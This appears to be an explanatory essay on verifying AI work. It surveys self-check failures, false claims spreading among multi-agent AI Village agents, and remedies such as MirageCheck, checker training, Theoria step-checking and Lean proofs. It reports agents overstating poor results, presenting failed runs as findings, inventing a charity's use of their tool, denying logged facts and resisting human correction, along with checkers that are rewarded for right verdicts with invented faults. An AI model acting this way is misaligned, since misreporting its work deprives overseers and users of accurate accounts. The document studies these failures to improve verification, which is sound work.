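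One mistake shows why such work is hard to check. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A checker that compared the report with the data would have found that they matched, because the runs had failed. To find the mistake, it would have had to examine the settings to learn why they failed.

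A second round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

This extends the evidence on self-preference to current models and open-ended work. But the models were choosing between AI and human output, so they may have favoured AI work in general rather than their own. Rajasekaran also describes Claude as generous towards the output of language models, without limiting this to its own. Epoch could distinguish between the two explanations by showing each model another model's attempt at the same task.

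Agents may also describe poor results as good ones. In another Epoch test, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and the agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

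### False claims in the AI Village

Overstated claims can grow when agents pass them on. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, observed this in the AI Village, a long-running project by AI Digest. Its 27 agents, which run on models from several companies, spend eight hours a day on goals such as raising money for charity. They have their own computers, a group chat and email.

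In one project, the agents built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably an automatic one. The agents treated the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and saved that conclusion in their memory for later messages. They eventually told people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The original email contradicted this, but the agents were working from their saved notes.

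The way memory works in the Village makes this more likely. After 40 actions, an agent writes down what it wants to remember, and it later condenses these notes to save space. It can keep a line such as "I verified before reporting" but drop the details of the check. Within a session, agents often catch such errors by looking at their action logs. Later, only the conclusion may be left, and other agents may build on it.

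Checking the record didn't always settle disputes between agents. In a game where some agents secretly played saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed its role in the group chat. Opus 4.5 pointed this out, and Sonnet denied it. Opus 4.6 then produced timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with public messages. Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt the evidence, and Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information". In the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, no agent went back to a source to check another's factual claim. Opus 4.6 did so in this game, but the group still abandoned the accusation, which was correct.

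In the same game, an agent running on a DeepSeek model claimed to have found a hidden message in the uneven spacing of GPT-5's code. There was no message, but the group voted GPT-5 out. The rules encouraged agents to lie and to suspect one another, so false accusations may be less common in ordinary work.

But agents also resisted correction outside the game. They once spent a day looking for a document that had never existed, and when people told them it didn't exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. Their logs recorded a long search, but that wasn't evidence that the document existed.

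Kozobarich doesn't say how many claims the agents checked correctly, so these stories can't establish how often checking fails. They do show that models from different companies can accept the same false claim when they share a chat and notes.

### What cases add to experiments

Reports from use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. For example, an evaluator may find a fault and then produce reasons to dismiss it, which an experiment that records only the verdict would miss. A test with a fixed question won't reveal that the agent doing the work tends to replace the problem with an easier one. Reports from use also show how people respond to a checker, including whether engineers act on its comments and whether they become less careful.

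Only an experiment can show what caused an improvement. Rajasekaran changed the evaluator's instructions and saw its verdicts improve, which is fairly direct evidence. But QED changed the checker's context, its instructions and possibly its model, and no comparison separates their effects. The false acceptance rate is harder to measure, because someone has to find the errors that the checker passed. In QED, experts read every accepted proof. OpenAI could estimate the rate by having experts check a random sample of the pull requests that its reviewer left without comment, although the experts would miss some bugs too.

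People also choose which stories to report, which biases the evidence toward either successes or failures. Builders are more likely to write about a checker that eventually worked, while an observer of the AI Village tends to pick the strangest failures. Experiments can reduce this bias because researchers can choose the tasks and the measure before they see any results.

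## Trials of remedies

Asking a model to recheck its answer often adds little. Researchers have tried giving the checker something specific to observe, training it, having it inspect one step at a time, and replacing it with an ordinary program.

### A test that can prove the answer wrong

Jin and colleagues, who ran the VeriMap audit of medical image models, also designed a remedy called MirageCheck. It rechecks only the answers that an ordinary self-check has accepted. The same model performs each step in a new session, without extra training or access to the correct answer.

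Take an invented example. A chest X-ray shows a white patch on the right-hand side of the image, and the question is which lung contains it. X-rays usually show patients as if they were facing the viewer, so this side of the image is the patient's left, and a letter L in the corner marks it. The model answers "right lung", and its self-check accepts the answer. MirageCheck then has the model answer again without seeing its earlier answer, and this time it says "left lung". Three steps follow:

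1. In Contrast, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "Is the white patch on the same side as the letter L?"
2. In Measure, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It records that the patch and the letter are on the same side.
3. In Bind, the model sees that record and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It picks "left lung" because the record supports it, and the system withdraws its acceptance of "right lung".

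The new answer helps to decide what to look for, but it doesn't count as a vote against the old one.

Jin and colleagues first tried the idea in a separate probe. It caught 2,809 of the false acceptances (23.9%) but also overturned 1,064 of the correct ones (12.1%). By these figures, the share of accepted answers that were right rose only from about 43% to 46%.

The full method cut the average false acceptance rate by 14.6 points, from 59.4% with the strongest comparable baseline to 44.8%. In that baseline, the model describes the relevant parts of the image before it sees the proposed answer, then judges the answer. The ordinary self-check had a rate of 71.0%. The 14.6-point figure is based on the results for each model. The results for each dataset imply a cut of 19.4 points, although both sets of results should average the same 30 combinations of model and dataset.

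MirageCheck also rejected more correct answers than the ordinary self-check did. Its published scores imply that it accepted about 64% of correct answers, compared with 81% for the self-check. For a model that is right 41% of the time, about half of the answers MirageCheck accepted would be correct, only a few percentage points more than with the self-check.

MirageCheck needed about nine model calls per answer. To test whether the extra calls explained its improvement, Jin and colleagues took a majority vote of nine ordinary self-checks. The vote accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56% of the same answers. The comparison covers fewer than half of the 2,400 cases, because the methods often failed to return a usable verdict.

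On one dataset, the researchers also tried withdrawing acceptance whenever the model's new answer differed from its old one. This lowered false acceptance from 72.5% to 64.9%, while MirageCheck lowered it to 40.3%. Rejecting the same number of answers as MirageCheck, but at random, made the checker worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Letting the model see both answers while it looked at the image during Measure raised false acceptance by a modest 3.0 points. Revealing which answer was the original during Bind made no significant difference.

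The method depends on finding a question that settles the matter and on reading the image correctly. In a test where checkers had to locate a marked box, they reached a correct verdict in 57% of attempts when given the coordinate that settled the question, 48% when given no coordinate, and 44% when given a correct but irrelevant one. Extra information helped only when it bore on the disputed point, and even then these small models often failed to use it.

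MirageCheck was also better at preventing a loss of accuracy than at correcting errors. In the five-round feedback loop where ordinary self-checks had lowered accuracy, MirageCheck kept it at 41.3%, almost exactly where it started. The method can't resolve a medical question that depends on the patient's history, because no observation of the image can settle it.

### Training models to check

A model can also learn to check better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and a reward makes the better ones more likely.

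Each model attempted a problem eight times, and a program marked the attempts against the known answer. The researchers discarded problems on which every attempt was wrong, then selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The model was shown a problem and one of its own answers, judged whether the answer was right, and received a reward if its verdict matched the program's mark. If the numbers had not been equal, a model that solved most problems could have collected most of the reward by accepting every answer.

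Chen and colleagues tested whether the skill carried over to another model's work by having the models judge solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows how often their verdicts were correct.

| Checker | Before training | Trained to solve problems | Trained to check its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
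| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The skill carried over, but for the largest model, learning to check was less than a point better than learning to solve. The other model was related to the checkers, since DeepSeek built it on a Qwen model, so the test doesn't show how well they would judge a model from an unrelated family. The table gives only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the checkers accepted.

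More surprisingly, models trained only to check also became better at solving. Across six mathematics benchmarks, they solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of the problems, in order of size, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for models trained to solve. The largest checking-trained model used about a quarter as much text as its solving-trained counterpart. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the largest model the best result, 40.3%.

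Rewarding only the verdict has a weakness, because a checker can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this when they trained a model to check written proofs. Experts had scored a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the checker earned

reward = 1 − |its score − the expert's score|

If a proof deserves 0 because one step divides by zero, a checker that gives it 0 earns the full reward even if it reports an invented fault elsewhere instead. Someone revising the proof from this review would change a sound step and leave the real mistake in place.

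Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to judge the first one's reviews. Experts rated how well each review's complaints held up, and the second checker learned to predict those ratings. The first checker's reward became

reward = format × score accuracy × quality of the review

The format term is 1 if the review has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. A review that rests on an invented fault can now receive no reward, even if its score is right. The average quality of reviews, as measured by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the first checker had just been trained to raise the second's ratings, so some of the rise may reflect what the second checker tends to rate highly rather than better reviews.

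The second checker also saved labour. To label new proofs, the researchers collected many reviews of each one, and the second checker tested any faults they reported. If enough reviews with confirmed faults agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If the second checker confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof counted as correct. This procedure replaced the human experts in the last two rounds of training. It relies on the fact that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one.

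The finished model checked its own proofs in competitions. It started with 64 attempts at each problem and reviewed each attempt 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews per problem before the first revision. Human experts gave the highest-scoring proofs 118 of 120 points on the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Self-checking can therefore work well after this kind of training, at least with a large compute budget.

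Other groups have adopted the idea of checking the checker. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses it to prepare training data, and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses it to reward a checker during training.

However, Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found little benefit from it. They tested Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems, in a loop where the author model revised its solution after each rejection. Rewarding the checker's verdicts helped only slightly, and adding a second checker had little effect. This isn't a close test of the original method, because Qwen3-8B is far smaller than DeepSeek's model and they used GPT-5.2 as the second checker, since they didn't have DeepSeek's.

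Training on reference solutions worked. A model that can't find a flaw can often find it when it has a correct solution to compare with. Wu and Raghunathan gave one copy of the model the reference solution and trained another copy, which did not see the solution, to give the same feedback. After 20 rounds of checking and revision, accuracy was 27.4% with the trained checker and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest questions in a set of science problems, accuracy was 21.0% with the trained checker, compared with 2.1%.

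The two studies' results probably differ because they gave the checker different jobs. Chen and colleagues mostly needed a verdict, while revising a solution also requires an explanation of what is wrong. When Wu and Raghunathan supplied perfectly accurate verdicts, adding the untrained checker's explanations raised accuracy by 5.2 points on one set of problems, and the trained checker's explanations added another 3.2.

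All three methods need problems with known solutions or proofs that experts have scored. These are easy to find in school mathematics but much harder to find for work like designing a web page. However, the training happens only once, and a trained checker then needs no more computation per check than an untrained one of the same size.

### Checking one step at a time

A checker that reads a whole argument can overlook an unstated assumption. In *Theoria* (2026), Saldivar and Slivinski describe a system that tries to expose such assumptions. One model answers the question, and another rewrites the answer as a series of states. Each state lists what the argument has established and what it still has to find. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation, or a fact given in the problem.

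In the shop's refund error, the author's reasoning is roughly "add up the amount column to get net sales". The first state would contain only the information in the request and the table's description. Getting from there to net sales requires a line stating that refunds have negative amounts. Nothing in the problem supports that line, nor does any theorem or calculation, so the judge for that step should reject it. If the rewriting model leaves the line out, the step to net sales has no support, and the judge should reject that step instead.

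Separate judges check the initial state, the citations, the computations and the facts taken from the problem. Another model filters out pedantic objections. If a serious objection remains, the system tries a limited number of repairs, and it does not certify the answer if they fail.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level questions. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key (91.4%). The model that supplied the answers was right on 83.8% of all the questions, so the certified answers were more accurate than the full set. But the model was right on 58 of the 80 questions whose answers Theoria did not certify.

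Simpler methods did about as well on this measure. The researchers asked Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex to give each complete answer a confidence score, then took the 105 answers that each model scored highest. Of these, 97 were right for Claude Opus and 98 for Codex. The differences from Theoria were not statistically significant.

Theoria's format had a clearer advantage on planted errors. Given 95 proofs with one such error each, GPT-5.5 checked them either step by step or as a whole.

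| Planted error | Caught step by step | Caught in the whole proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden assumption | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

As Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted, the advantage appeared with missing assumptions, which become visible only when the author has to write them down. Wrong numbers are visible in any format. However, the errors were planted, as in Song's experiment, and models may find their own harder to spot.

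The three methods also failed on different problems. Between them, Theoria and the two whole-answer judges passed wrong answers on 15 problems, and on 13 of these at least one method avoided the mistake. On the other two, all three failed. (The paper also says that no problem defeats both methods in any pair, but its own lists contradict this.)

Saldivar and Slivinski attribute the small overlap to the difference in format, but the evidence for this is thin. Theoria and Codex shared four errors, as many as Opus and Codex, which both judged whole answers. Evidently, two judges with the same format can also fail on different problems. Theoria and Opus shared only two errors, but that is about the number expected if each method had passed eight of the 30 wrong answers at random. The comparison also lists eight errors for Theoria, while the main result lists nine, and only six problems appear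 on both lists.

Combining the methods brought a small gain. When at least two of the three had to approve an answer, 109 answers were accepted and 102 of them (93.6%) were correct, compared with 93.3% for Codex alone. Requiring all three to approve raised the share of correct answers to 97.0%, but left only 67 answers.

The step-by-step format doesn't suit every subject. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Theoria certified all seven in general physics but only seven of 22 in organic chemistry, where the reasoning was hard to break into justified steps. Theoria can also miss a misreading of the question. If the first state changes "at most" to "at least" and the judge for that state doesn't detect the change, the answer will be wrong even if every later step is properly justified.

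### Programs as checkers

Running a program shows what it does with a given input, so running it on a single month with refunds and a known total would expose the shop's error.

A passing test proves much less, because it covers only the inputs someone chose. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so testing them all is usually impractical. The tests may also share the code's mistakes.

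A formal proof can cover every input. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language, and a program called the kernel checks each step. The check doesn't depend on whether the author is a person or a model, or on how convincing the explanation sounds.

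The most famous example came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on one line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, which ran to about 17 million lines.

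Nobody could have reviewed that much code by reading it, but the Lean community certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they established:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
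- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the proven theorem with Mathlib's version.
- The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

Only the first of these required people to judge meaning, and they had to judge only a short statement instead of 17 million lines. The main attraction of a proof checker is that the text people still have to read can be far shorter than the work they want to check.

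They do have to read it, however. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains why in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post he wrote after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it had.

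The shop could make the same mistake if it used Lean to prove that `monthly_sales` always returns the sum of the amount column for a month. The proof would be valid, but the forecast would still be wrong because the shop wanted sales minus refunds. A correct specification would have to include how the table stores refunds, and somebody would have to check the table to find out.

The proof checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and an older version of an independent checker. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the false proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two programs. A third checker had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

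Experts disagree about how much a second, independent checker helps. Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that had got past a kernel. De Moura, Lean's creator, replies in effect that the second checker still helped, because the false proof needed two separate bugs and developers had already fixed one of them. As with N-version programming, a second checker makes failure less likely but not impossible, and an AI author that searches for bugs can find inputs on which both checkers fail.

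De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes stronger checkers that Lean's developers have since added. One comes with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, provided that set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns this checker into a working program could still have bugs, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. The Lean community used both on the Riemann proof.

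These checks show that the theorem is true, but not why. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. This hardly matters to someone who only needs the result, but a mathematician who wants to use the ideas elsewhere still has most of the work to do.

### What each remedy needs

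The measured effects in this table come from different tasks and models, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Remedy | What it needs | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirageCheck | An observation that would settle the matter | False acceptance 14.6 points lower than the best comparable method | About nine model calls per answer, and more right answers rejected |
| Training a checker | Problems with known answers, expert scores or reference solutions | Verdicts on a related model's solutions correct 5 to 17 points more often | Labelled data and computation, mostly before use |
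| Theoria | An argument that breaks into justified steps | 90 of 95 planted errors caught, compared with 79 | Many judgments per answer, and many right answers declined |
| A proof checker | A formal statement of what somebody wants | No invalid proof accepted, apart from bugs in the checker | Writing the statement and a fully formal proof |

The choice of check often depends on what the task already provides. The Riemann hypothesis came with a formal statement that experts had vetted, so the remaining work was to find a proof. A shop's forecasting code has no such statement, but the shop has old accounts, and testing the code against one month of them takes almost no effort. A legal argument may have neither, but it can usually cite a source for each claim, so it suits step-by-step checking.

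The choice of remedy also depends on how much work there is to check. Training makes sense for a company that checks millions of similar outputs and can pay for labels once. For a single unusual report, it would be cheaper to use nine or even ninety calls on the few claims that matter most.

The methods can also be combined. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest that a computer algebra program could redo the calculations in Theoria's steps and that Lean could verify some of the theorems those steps cite. In the shop's case, splitting the argument into steps would expose the assumption about refunds, and a program could then look up a refund row to test it.
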